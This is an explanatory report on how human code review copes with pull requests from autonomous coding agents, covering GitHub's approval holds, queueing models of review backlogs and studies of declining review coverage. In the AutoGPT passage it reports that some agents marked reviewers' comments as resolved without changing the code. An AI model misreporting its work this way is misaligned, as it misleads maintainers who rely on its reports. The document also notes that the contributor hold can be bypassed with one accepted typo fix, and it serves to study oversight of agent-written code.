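# Human review of code changes made by autonomous agents

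## How a code change is reviewed and where agents enter

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Most software teams do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes that an author submits to someone with authority over the project to accept or refuse. Code review descends from a more formal practice called code inspection. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe inspection as an intensive meeting with defined roles, such as moderator and reviewer. Pull requests replaced the meeting with written comments that people can make whenever they have time.

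Until recently, pull requests nearly always came from a person or a simple bot that updated version numbers. Now they also come from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and submit code changes over many steps with little or no human input. Developers disagree sharply about whether people should keep reading every pull request. StrongDM, a company that sells access-control software, forbids human review of the code its agents produce. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, require human review of every pull request.

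### From submission to release

Suppose a user of an open-source calendar program finds that it puts 29 February on the wrong weekday. The project keeps its code in a repository on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, where outsiders cannot change it directly. So she makes a fork (her own copy of the repository), fixes the bug there, and opens a pull request asking the project to accept the fix. A reader first sees the diff, the line-by-line record of what the pull request adds and removes. The diff shows only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code, so the reader has to know already, or find out, whether a distant part of the program relied on the old behaviour.

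Opening the pull request normally starts automated tests and scans, which developers often call continuous integration (CI). On GitHub, a project defines these checks in workflows, which are files of instructions that a server runs. These files are stored in the repository with the code, so a pull request can change the checks as well as the program.

The author or a tool then picks one or more human reviewers, who read the diff and comment on particular lines. The author replies and revises the code, and this repeats until someone accepts the pull request, rejects it or gives up on it. Accepting it means merging it into the project's code. The people with the authority to do that are the project's maintainers, who are often unpaid volunteers.

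A project can set conditions that a code change must meet before it is merged. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the main ones: a minimum number of approvals from people with write access (permission to change the project's code), approval from the designated owner of the affected files, and a passing result on named checks. Busy projects can add a merge queue, which tests each approved change together with the ones ahead of it, since two fixes that work separately may break each other. However, a skipped check counts as passed, and an approval still stands after the author adds new code unless the project has chosen to cancel stale approvals. Administrators are exempt from all these conditions by default. An approval also no longer has to come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can authorise Copilot, the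 company's AI assistant, to approve changes, though this option is off by default.

Users get the merged fix only when the project builds and publishes a new version, called a release, or when a company updates a running service. Our calendar user may wait weeks for a release, while a company that runs a website may give its customers the merged code within an hour. Other programs that depend on the calendar code will then take in the new version, often without anyone reading what changed. For many changes, the review before the merge is therefore the last time a person deliberately looks at the code.

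### The hold on a newcomer's checks

If the calendar user has never contributed to the project, she sees a message that a maintainer must approve her automated checks before they start.

GitHub introduced this hold in April 2021 because people were using pull requests to mine cryptocurrency (GitHub, 2021). They would fork a project, put mining code into a pull request, and let the project's automated checks run it at GitHub's expense. When GitHub blocked the abuse, it sometimes blocked the project owners' accounts too. At launch, nobody could opt out of the hold, and an approval covered only the current commit (one saved set of changes), so any later commit needed a new approval.

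To release the checks, a maintainer opens the list of changed files, looks especially carefully at the workflows folder, and presses a button. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* adds that the platform deletes runs left waiting for more than 30 days. A maintainer therefore has to read a newcomer's pull request before any test has shown whether the code works.

Projects can choose among three levels. The mildest holds back checks only for people who are new to both GitHub and the project, the default does so for anyone without a merged change in that project, and the strictest does so for everyone outside it. GitHub warns in its documentation that an attacker can get around the first two by having one typo correction accepted. The levels are meant to stop strangers from using up computing time, and checks from a fork ordinarily have no access to the project's secrets, such as passwords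 and signing keys.

The exceptions to this hold matter more for security than the hold itself. Workflows that a project attaches to the `pull_request_target` event run in the context of the project's own trusted code, and they start regardless of the hold. A project that runs checks on its own machines takes a further risk, because malicious code in an approved pull request will run inside its infrastructure.

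GitHub also holds the checks on pull requests from Copilot's coding agent until someone approves them, and those workflows may have access to secrets. In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators skip this approval for teams that would rather iterate quickly (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Approval remained the default, and GitHub warns that skipping it may let unreviewed agent code gain write access to the repository.

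### What review is for

Code review exists partly to find defects. Newman and colleagues also list improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of what is changing, and sharing ownership of the result. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, add onboarding new developers and governance, which is roughly who decides what the software becomes.

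Security belongs with defect-finding but is harder, because someone who plants a flaw will put it where the reviewer is least likely to look, whereas an honest mistake may be anywhere in the diff. Shared understanding helps later, when the author of the leap-year fix is no longer available and whoever reviewed it can repair it. Accountability means that a named person accepted the change and has to answer for it.

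Much of the argument over whether agents can take over review depends on these purposes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost. It takes its list of goals from earlier research by Bacchelli and Bird: detecting defects, enforcing style and standards, transferring knowledge, and maintaining team awareness. Its strongest argument is that human reviewers tend to approve an agent's code because it looks right and passes the tests, while real scrutiny takes too much effort. The paper proposes having an independent agent review the code and calling in a person only when an agent is uncertain or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

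Accountability is a large part of why Debian and OWASP insist on a human, but it is not on that list of four. An agent may well find the bug, but employers can't discipline it and users can't hold it to a promise. If whoever deploys the reviewing agent takes on the responsibility, as a defender of the paper could argue, that person is vouching for code that nobody has read.

Where human review continues, it may also be losing some of its other purposes. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71% agreed that it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% said it had not. These are impressions from one company, but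 they are consistent with each other, because reviewers who spend less time on details have less chance to learn from them.

### Who reviews, and whom a project can refuse

In a company, the author and reviewer have the same employer. Management can set aside paid hours for review, and the reviewer expects to work with the author again. A reviewer who turns down a colleague's pull request usually asks for a better version, because the team still needs the work done.

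A volunteer project can't order anyone to review a change, but it can refuse anyone's contribution. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang draws on long experience of bringing outside contributions into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and distinguishes between reviewing teammates and reviewing strangers. Review between teammates builds an understanding that both will use for years. It is unclear whether a maintainer wants to invest in building that with a stranger who is passing through, so ezyang recommends giving each unknown contributor one chance and closing unwanted pull requests with a brief reason. He concedes that this is hard on beginners who hoped to start out in open source.

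Accepting a change also commits the project to maintaining it. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at AutoGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents, says that whoever merges another person's AI output has to maintain it from then on. SQLite, a database engine, accepts bug reports from the public but no code. Since February 2026, any project on GitHub can do something similar in its settings by turning off pull requests or restricting them to people who already have write access (GitHub, 2026), though a company could hardly do that to its own staff.

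### Three ways an agent's code arrives

Inside a company, an employee gives an agent a task and a colleague reviews the resulting pull request. The reviewer knows who asked for the change and can message that person, but the name on the pull request does not show whether the employee has read the code. Developers told Newman and colleagues about authors who took poor care of their own submissions, and some interviewees noticed a weaker sense of ownership over code that AI had written.

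GitHub has one safeguard against a person assigning a change to Copilot and approving it alone. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count toward the number the project requires, so someone else must also approve. The rule has no effect in projects that require no approvals, where a second reader is often missing. In public GitHub repositories, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-authored pull requests was 21.5%. They are cautious about such comparisons because whether agents' pull requests fall above or below the human rate depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as the author.

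An outside contributor can also submit an agent's output under his own name. The maintainer then sees only a username, any account history, and a description that the agent may also have written. Some tools label their changes. AutoGPT's maintainers, for example, could recognise pull requests from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by the commit trailer, a line the tool adds to the message accompanying a change. But the maintainer needs to know about the person, and the trailer only identifies the tool. In frenck.dev's *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions*, a maintainer of the home-automation project Home Assistant contrasts a passer-by who tells an agent to fix an issue and pastes in the result with an experienced developer who uses AI to write tests for code she understands. Their submissions may look alike at first. He proposes the rule "if you submit the work, you own the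 work", which is fair, but a volunteer maintainer can't enforce it if the contributor never comes back.

Finally, an agent may act through its own account, with no person approving each submission. The maintainer may then not know who operates the agent, whether the operator knows about the pull request, or whether a comment will reach a person. AutoGPT comes close to this situation. It had around 150 open pull requests when GitHub interviewed Tindle in May, and a big chunk of them were written by agents, including Copilot and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves. The interview does not separate the pull requests that people submitted from those that agents sent unprompted. Some agents marked reviewers' comments as resolved without changing the code. To involve a person, AutoGPT requires a signed contributor agreement. Signing it involves logging in through a browser,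 which agents do badly and most owners would not want them to do. The project closes the pull request if the agreement is still unsigned after a week. A signature establishes that a person is involved, but that person may not have read the change.

### Cheap to write, costly to check

The difficulty in all of these cases is that a change now takes little effort to write but is still laborious to check. Someone has to understand the change, try its behaviour, think about unusual inputs and consider who will maintain it. The effort of preparing a pull request also used to turn some people away before a maintainer saw anything, as frenck.dev points out.

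The companies that build the models report the highest shares of AI-written code, by their own counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production in May. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's work. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Pichai (2026) said in April that AI generates 75% of Google's new code and engineers approve it. The share had been 50% the previous autumn. He did not explain how Google counts AI-generated code.

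Both firms sell coding tools, and their engineers are unusually keen users of them, so their figures are weak evidence about software in general. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a study in the journal *Science* that attributed about 29% of Python functions from US developers on GitHub to AI, with lower shares in other countries. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review has become a new bottleneck. The company cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

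## How review queues grow when changes arrive faster

A review bottleneck like Anthropic's forms when pull requests come in faster than people can examine them. Queueing theory describes this with two rates. The arrival rate (λ) is the number of pull requests arriving per week. The service rate (μ) is the project's review capacity, the number of pull requests reviewers can finish per week if there is always another one waiting. The arrival rate divided by the service rate is the utilisation, the share of review capacity in use.

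The average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate times the average time an item spends there, or L = λW. John Little proved this result, known as Little's law, in 1961. It holds for any queue that stays roughly the same size in the long run, whatever order people work in and however irregular the arrivals. Outsiders can use it to estimate how long a public project's pull requests stay open, because anyone can count the open ones. If a project has 150 open pull requests, about as many as AutoGPT had in May, and receives 30 a week, each one stays open for five weeks on average.

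### From spare capacity to waiting time

The simplest formula for how the wait changes as arrivals rise is W = 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the service rate, λ is the arrival rate, and W is the mean time from submission to decision, including the review itself. Little's law doesn't show this relationship. The formula holds only if a single reviewer, or a team working as one, takes changes in order of arrival and nobody withdraws a change. Changes must arrive independently at a steady average rate, and the service rate must be higher than the arrival rate. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and very long ones are rare.

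If a project's reviewers have a combined 20 hours a week and an average change takes 45 minutes to review, they can review about 26.7 changes a week.

| New changes per week | Utilisation | Mean time in the system | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | about 1 day | 3 |
| 25 | 94% | about 4 days | 15 |
| 26 | 97.5% | about 10 days | 39 |
| 30 | 112.5% | keeps rising | grows by 3.3 a week |

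Increasing arrivals by a quarter, from 20 to 25 a week, quadruples the time each change takes to get through review, because that time depends only on spare capacity (μ − λ), which shrinks from 6.7 changes a week to 1.7. Even at 20 arrivals a queue forms, because changes come in bunches and reviewers can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. At 30 the formula no longer applies, because the reviewers fall behind by 3.3 changes every week. After a year, 173 changes would be waiting, and a new one would wait six and a half weeks. To get back to one day at that arrival rate, the project would need 27.5 reviewer-hours a week instead of 20.

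Revisions also use up review capacity. Suppose one review in four ends with the author reworking the change and sending it back for another full review. Then 20 new changes a week produce 26.7 reviews, which is the project's full capacity, so a team that seemed comfortable at 75% of capacity has no slack. Revisions also take the author's time. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, a synthesis of research on coding agents, reports that an average change at Google takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it.

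Bhati also draws on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. After developers adopted autonomous agents, commits rose by 180%, but projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. Bhati interprets this gap as a sign that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing, testing and releasing it. That is plausible, but queues may not explain the whole gap, because a project can put more commits into each release without any of them waiting long.

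### What it costs to sift

In the example, every change received a full review. A maintainer who receives many poor submissions is more likely to glance at each one, close the hopeless ones and review the rest fully. Suppose a glance takes s minutes, a full review takes r minutes, and a share p of all submissions survives the glance and is merged. The maintainer has to glance at 1/p submissions on average to find one such change, so each merged change takes s/p + r minutes.

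If reviewers glance at every submission for 5 minutes and spend another 45 minutes reviewing each good one, each merged change takes 55 minutes of their time when half the submissions are good and 95 minutes when one in ten is. For a project that merges ten changes a week, that drop in quality would increase the work from about nine hours to nearly sixteen for the same number of merged changes.

Xavier Portilla Edo estimates that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate and the other nine waste a maintainer's time, according to Danjou in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. Edo is an infrastructure lead at the AI company Voiceflow and a core team member of the open-source project Genkit. Danjou gives no count to support the estimate.

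*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests that 489 popular Python projects had closed by November 2025. The projects had merged 77% of them, with rates ranging from 38% for Cognition's Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex.

Both numbers could be right, because they probably describe pull requests from different senders. The Python data include pull requests that a project's own developers asked an agent to write, and developers usually want the changes they request. Edo's complaint is about maintainers' wasted time, which suggests that he had submissions from outsiders in mind. For a team working with its own agents, sifting takes little time. Each merged change requires 58 minutes of reviewers' time at Devin's merge rate and 51 at Codex's. The time rises steeply only at the low merge rates that a project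 open to outsiders may face, reaching 145 minutes when one in twenty changes is merged.

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that the glance always gives the right answer. Danjou complains that AI-generated code looks right but often isn't. If five minutes isn't enough to tell good changes from bad ones, every submission also needs the full review, and the review time per accepted change becomes (s + r)/p. If one submission in ten is good, that is 500 minutes, or more than eight hours.

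### How many pull requests agents open

The first large count of pull requests opened by agents comes from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025). Its dataset, AIDev, contained 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened on GitHub by 22 June 2025. Codex alone opened 411,621 of them, or about 11,000 a day since its release on 16 May. Only 7,122 of the 456,535 pull requests were in repositories with at least 500 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity), an average of about eight for each of the 856 repositories. AIDev has since grown to 932,791 pull requests.

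GitHub published its yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that GitHub counted 110 million such pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over those six months.

The March number agrees with one that Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, gave earlier in the year, which AI & I, a podcast he appeared on, reported as 17 million. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu*, a Turkish news report relaying figures from The Information, gives a count of about 4 million for September 2025. If GitHub counted the same thing each time, agents' monthly pull requests grew about 27-fold in a year.

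The reported counts and shares imply that pull requests without a detected agent also grew, from roughly 85 million in March to around 160 million in September. Either people are submitting far more without agents, which would be surprising, or GitHub fails to detect a good deal of agent work.

Other counts are lower and differ from one another. AI World (2026) searched a million open-source repositories for agents named as co-authors and found them on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. Amplifying's *Languages*, a page that tracks six agents across public repositories in 32 programming languages, puts the share marked as agent work at 30.1%. Microsoft reported that pull requests linked to agents rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months, according to ETN's *Microsoftin data*, a Finnish article on the company's AI Diffusion report. The 2.3 million is a small fraction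 of Daigle's 17 million, although both figures describe early 2026.

Microsoft's and GitHub's figures probably differ because Microsoft counted only public repositories. The Microsoft report also put code pushes (uploads of commits to GitHub) at 380 million for the first quarter, while GitHub counted 17.9 billion over the year to September. The public counts are more relevant to volunteer maintainers, since much of GitHub's total must be companies' private work.

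### How people detect an agent's work

An outside researcher can recognise an agent only by the traces it leaves. Li and colleagues searched for branches (named lines of work that hold proposed changes) beginning with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`. They identified Devin by its bot account and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by the phrase "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the description. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) adds the instruction files that developers write for their agents and the email addresses that agents leave in commits. An October 2025 search for one Anthropic address returned about 2.7 million matches.

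Which agents a study finds depends largely on which traces it looks for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, compared AIDev's pull requests with the marks agents leave in commits and found almost entirely separate populations of agents. Counting only pull requests from bot accounts gives a very small total. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counted 88,943 pull requests opened by Copilot in 30 days, fewer than simple bots opened to update version numbers. It warns that many people submit AI-written changes under their own names.

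Amplifying can count pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules exactly because each works through its own bot or workflow. It has to estimate the number from Claude Code, Cursor and Codex using disclosures in the pull requests. Some agents that run in a developer's terminal, such as Google's Gemini CLI, act under that developer's identity and leave nothing public to count.

Most of these errors make the counts too low, because a developer can delete the co-author line or rename the branch. They also make comparisons between agents and people less reliable. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues treated a pull request as human if it had neither a bot author nor an agent's trace, so their human group almost certainly contains some agents' work. Some errors make the counts too high, because a person may have completely rewritten a pull request that began with an agent's first draft.

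Even a perfect count for the whole platform would be a poor guide to any one project's queue. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology describe 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, all in repositories with at least 100 stars. The median repository received one or two over the three months. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, but a few very heavy users account for that average.

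Those figures predate most of the growth. But even if the median project's inflow had since grown 27-fold, it would be getting only two to four agent pull requests a week. The invented project could handle that many if it were not already busy. The load varies so much between projects that an average across GitHub describes almost none of them.

### Where the queue model fails

Pull requests on GitHub have been getting through, although growth like GitHub's should have left more and more of them stuck if the service rate were fixed. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* reports nearly four times as many merges in September as a year earlier. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese report on Octoverse, adds that projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks in September, up from 83% in February. The rate for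 other pull requests stayed at about 86%.

Some of the extra review capacity came from the agents' users. In 78.9% of the agent pull requests in Raida and Hou's data, a single developer did the reviewing, correcting and merging. Help Net Security describes the usual routine as one person prompting the agent, editing a few lines and shipping the result. Each new user who works this way also adds a reviewer, even if the two are the same person. Maintainers who receive changes from strangers don't get this added capacity.

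Agents' pull requests don't arrive at a steady rate. Li and colleagues found a developer who opened 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after opening 176 without one in the previous three years. At the invented project, that burst would take up all the reviewers' time for six weeks, even if the yearly average looked manageable.

Differences in size also lengthen waits. Suppose nine changes in ten take 15 minutes to review and the tenth takes more than five hours. The average is still 45 minutes, but at 20 arrivals a week the mean time in the system rises from about one day to more than two, because small changes wait behind large ones. Reviewers can reduce this delay by taking the small changes first, but the large ones then wait even longer.

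An average wait also doesn't account for risk. A spelling correction can wait a month without harm, but a security fix can't. Bhati proposes matching scrutiny to risk. A risky change would get independent scans, extra tests, a review by the code's owner and a trial release to a few users, while a documentation fix would get much less. Bhati argues that if a person must read every line, a project can't accept more than its people can read, however fast its agents write. This is true, but a project may want that limit. Sorting by risk also requires someone or something to judge a change's risk before anyone has read it properly.

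The model also leaves out what people do when the queue gets long. Maintainers can stop accepting changes, as Steve Ruiz did when he closed all outside pull requests to his open-source project, tldraw. Contributors can give up, which keeps the backlog from growing forever, but at 30 arrivals a week, about one change in nine at the invented project would never get a review. Reviewers can also leave, and then the work falls on those who stay. If the project lost five of its 20 hours, it could review only 20 changes a week, a workload that used to take three quarters of its time.

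Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading faster. At 30 arrivals a week, cutting the average review from 45 minutes to 33 brings a change's time in the system back to about a day. A manager who watched only the length of the queue would not notice that each change was getting about a quarter less review time.

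## What happens to review when reviewers are overloaded

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found longer waits, more approvals without comment and more unreviewed changes at one company whose developers took up AI. The anonymous company is a mid-sized seller of business software with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set them the goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers, none of whom work there, studied the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

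The company did not limit its developers' spending on Cursor and Claude Code. By April 2026, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues think most companies would see smaller gains.

### How much of the increase came from AI

Output might have doubled for other reasons, such as pressure from the target. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't show the cause, because the early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted AI.

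He and colleagues therefore compare each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They adjust for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 25 when she starts using AI, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22. Her output rose by 25% and theirs by 10%, so the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 14% (1.25 divided by 1.10). Economists call this a "staggered" difference-in-differences design because people adopted the tools in different months.

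The model is log(y) = α + δ + β × Adopted, plus random variation, where y is one developer's number of pull requests in one month. α is that developer's usual level, and δ is whatever affected everyone in that month, such as a holiday or the target itself. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, so β is the change that came with adoption. He and colleagues estimate β at 0.20, which means about 22% more pull requests. When they let the effect grow with use, they estimate an increase of about 12% when a developer starts and 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

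The estimate of β is causal only if adopters' output would have moved in step with their colleagues' had they not adopted AI. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this, but a developer may have adopted AI and changed other habits in the same month. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since other versions of the calculation put the average gain anywhere from 14% to 42%, and two of those estimates were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The gain grows with use, but this is only an association, since productive people also use the tools more.

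### Where the extra changes went

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The number of reviewers seems to have grown only as fast as the number of active developers. If every developer both writes and reviews code, doubling the amount each person writes also doubles the amount each person has to review.

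Human review coverage, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person other than the author, fell from 89% to 68%. The table also converts these shares to numbers of pull requests, counting 310 in April 2026 for every 100 before the target. The figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly, and a pull request can have both human and automated review.

| What the pull request received | Share before | Share in April 2026 | Per 100 before | Per 310 in April 2026 |
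|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the volume of pull requests grew much faster. The number that only the author reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

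All these review figures only describe what happened at a single company over time, with no similar company to show what would have happened without AI. Some of the fall in coverage was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. That change is reasonable only if the automated reviewers catch what people would have caught.

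Careful review did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests on which a human reviewer left comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall merge times recovered because fewer changes received this kind of review.

### What a silent approval can mean

A silent approval is an approval without a written comment. Their trend depends on what they are measured against. At this company, silent approvals stayed at half of all pull requests, but they rose from about 56% to about 70% of the pull requests that people reviewed, and the number per reviewer doubled.

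A reviewer may also have good reasons to write nothing. The change may be trivial, the author may have explained it in conversation, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the only problem. But trivial changes don't explain the trend, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

The "substantive" category is also imperfect, because He and colleagues include any review with a human-written comment, whatever the comment says. A comment like "looks good" could qualify, so 21% may overstate the share of changes that received real criticism.

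The overload seems to have reduced attention to everything in the queue, including code that people wrote themselves. When He and colleagues compared pull requests from the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those with the company's AI label were as likely to get a human review as those without it.

### Why stable quality figures are not conclusive

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. Developers' own share of reverts also didn't rise after they adopted AI. If reviewers were letting more bad code through, the company should have had to undo more of it.

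He and colleagues also found that after merging a pull request with the AI label, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after merging one without it. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the developers seem to have been busier in general, rather than specifically with repairs.

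He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right. The same result is weaker evidence that nothing got worse. Someone has to notice a problem before anyone reverts the change, and fewer people were looking. The repair check misses a bug that a colleague fixes, that appears in another repository, or that takes more than two weeks to show up. The company may also have been applying its AI label to safer changes.

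He and colleagues also estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

### Whether open repositories show the same decline

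In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted reviews in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do AI work, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. They treated a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

In June 2026, people had reviewed 71% of merged pull requests with traces of AI use and 79% of those without. When Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository based on its number of regular contributors, the rate is 78% for both groups. Without weighting, a repository with five people and a thousand merged changes counts for far more than one with fifty people and a hundred merged changes. The gap therefore probably comes from projects that merge a large number of AI changes per person.

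Bodkin and colleagues separate out 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Fleet accounts are defined by volume alone, so they do not necessarily belong to people running many agents at once. Thirteen such accounts were already active in early 2024, when the researchers' methods detected no agents.

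These few accounts explain nearly all of the decline in overall coverage, which fell from 76% in January 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without them, coverage was 77% in both months. The set of repositories also changed. In the 332 that were active throughout, coverage including fleet accounts rose slightly, from 76% to 78%. So established open projects did not show the pattern that He and colleagues saw at their company.

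Comments declined more widely, including in reviewed pull requests without detected AI use. In that group, people wrote 4.0 comments on particular lines of code per thousand changed lines in early 2024 and 1.8 in June 2026. With detected AI use, the rate in June was 1.4. Much of the decline comes from pull requests getting longer, though Bodkin and colleagues take it as a sign of reduced attention. Their figures imply that comments per reviewed pull request, outside the AI group, fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1, while the average length rose by about two thirds. In June, people wrote an average of 1.1 comments per reviewed pull request, with or without detected AI use.

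### Changes from people who don't own the code

Maintainers usually review a newcomer's work more closely than a colleague's. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) asked in *On Autopilot?* whether this still holds for AI-assisted changes. They expanded the AIDev dataset with 174,567 pull requests that had no known agent, and used Git to find who had last edited each line of a project's files. They call someone with no surviving lines a non-owner.

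Among merged pull requests without a known agent, non-owners' changes received more comments than owners' changes, as is usual. They averaged 3.0 comments, compared with 2.6 for the half of owners with the most code. The pattern reversed for AI-assisted changes submitted from a person's account, where non-owners averaged 0.18 comments and the same group of owners averaged 0.68. Nobody except the author or a bot gave feedback on 87% of the non-owners' merged AI-assisted changes. These took about four hours on average to merge, while non-owners' changes without a known agent took nearly four days.

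The data don't establish that strangers are getting unread code into popular projects, though it looks that way. Someone with permission had to merge each change, and in many cases that may have been the person who wrote it. Gao and colleagues measured ownership just before a project's first AI-assisted pull request, so a developer hired the next week counts as a non-owner. So does a long-standing maintainer who uses a second username, because the study did not link accounts belonging to the same person. Gao and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that people gave AI the easy tasks.

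Pull requests that agents submitted from their own bot accounts showed the opposite pattern in the same data. Only 1.3% closed without human feedback, and merged ones averaged 3.25 comments. Part of this contrast probably comes from how GitHub records authorship. If a developer asks Copilot for a change and comments on the result, the bot is the author and the developer's comments count as outside feedback. If she runs Codex and submits the change from her own account, the same comments count as the author's, and any reading she did beforehand is not recorded.

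### Security and reverts differ by agent

Lighter review of agents' code would be more worrying if that code were generally worse than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. It found "security smells", which are patterns that often accompany a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into the program, in the code added by 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

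The average combines very different rates, such as 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code. But Claude Code's median pull request had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for humans, so there were many more places for a smell to appear. Its rate is also based on only 241 pull requests. The search can't show whether a pattern is exploitable, and it misses flaws that depend on how distant parts of a program work together, which are also hard to see in a diff.

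Reverts within 90 days varied as well.

| Author of the merged change | Followed by a revert | Compared with human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | about half the odds |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | no clear difference |
| Cursor | 11.4% | no clear difference |
| People | 11.5% | |
| Copilot | 12.5% | no clear difference |
| Devin | 14.5% | about 1.3 times the odds |

Kraishan found these reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses changes that someone rewrote without saying so in the commit message, and it may count a revert of a different change to the same file.

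Codex had the fewest reverts and the least recorded review. Only 5.4% of its pull requests had any review on record, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. This comparison provides no evidence that less recorded review leads to more reverts. It also doesn't show that review is useless, because developers chose which agent to use for each task and may have given Codex work that was easy to check.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues measured quality differently, by counting commits that introduced a bug. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs. Most differences were not statistically significant. Like Kraishan's data, theirs cover only changes that passed whatever review there was, so they can't show how many more bugs would have been merged if reviewers had been more overloaded.

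### Why merges get faster while discussions get longer

Several researchers report that agents' changes merge quickly and with little discussion, while others report that they need more discussion than human changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), for example, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more review rounds on AI-generated code. This does not necessarily mean that an agent's pull request goes back for revision more often.

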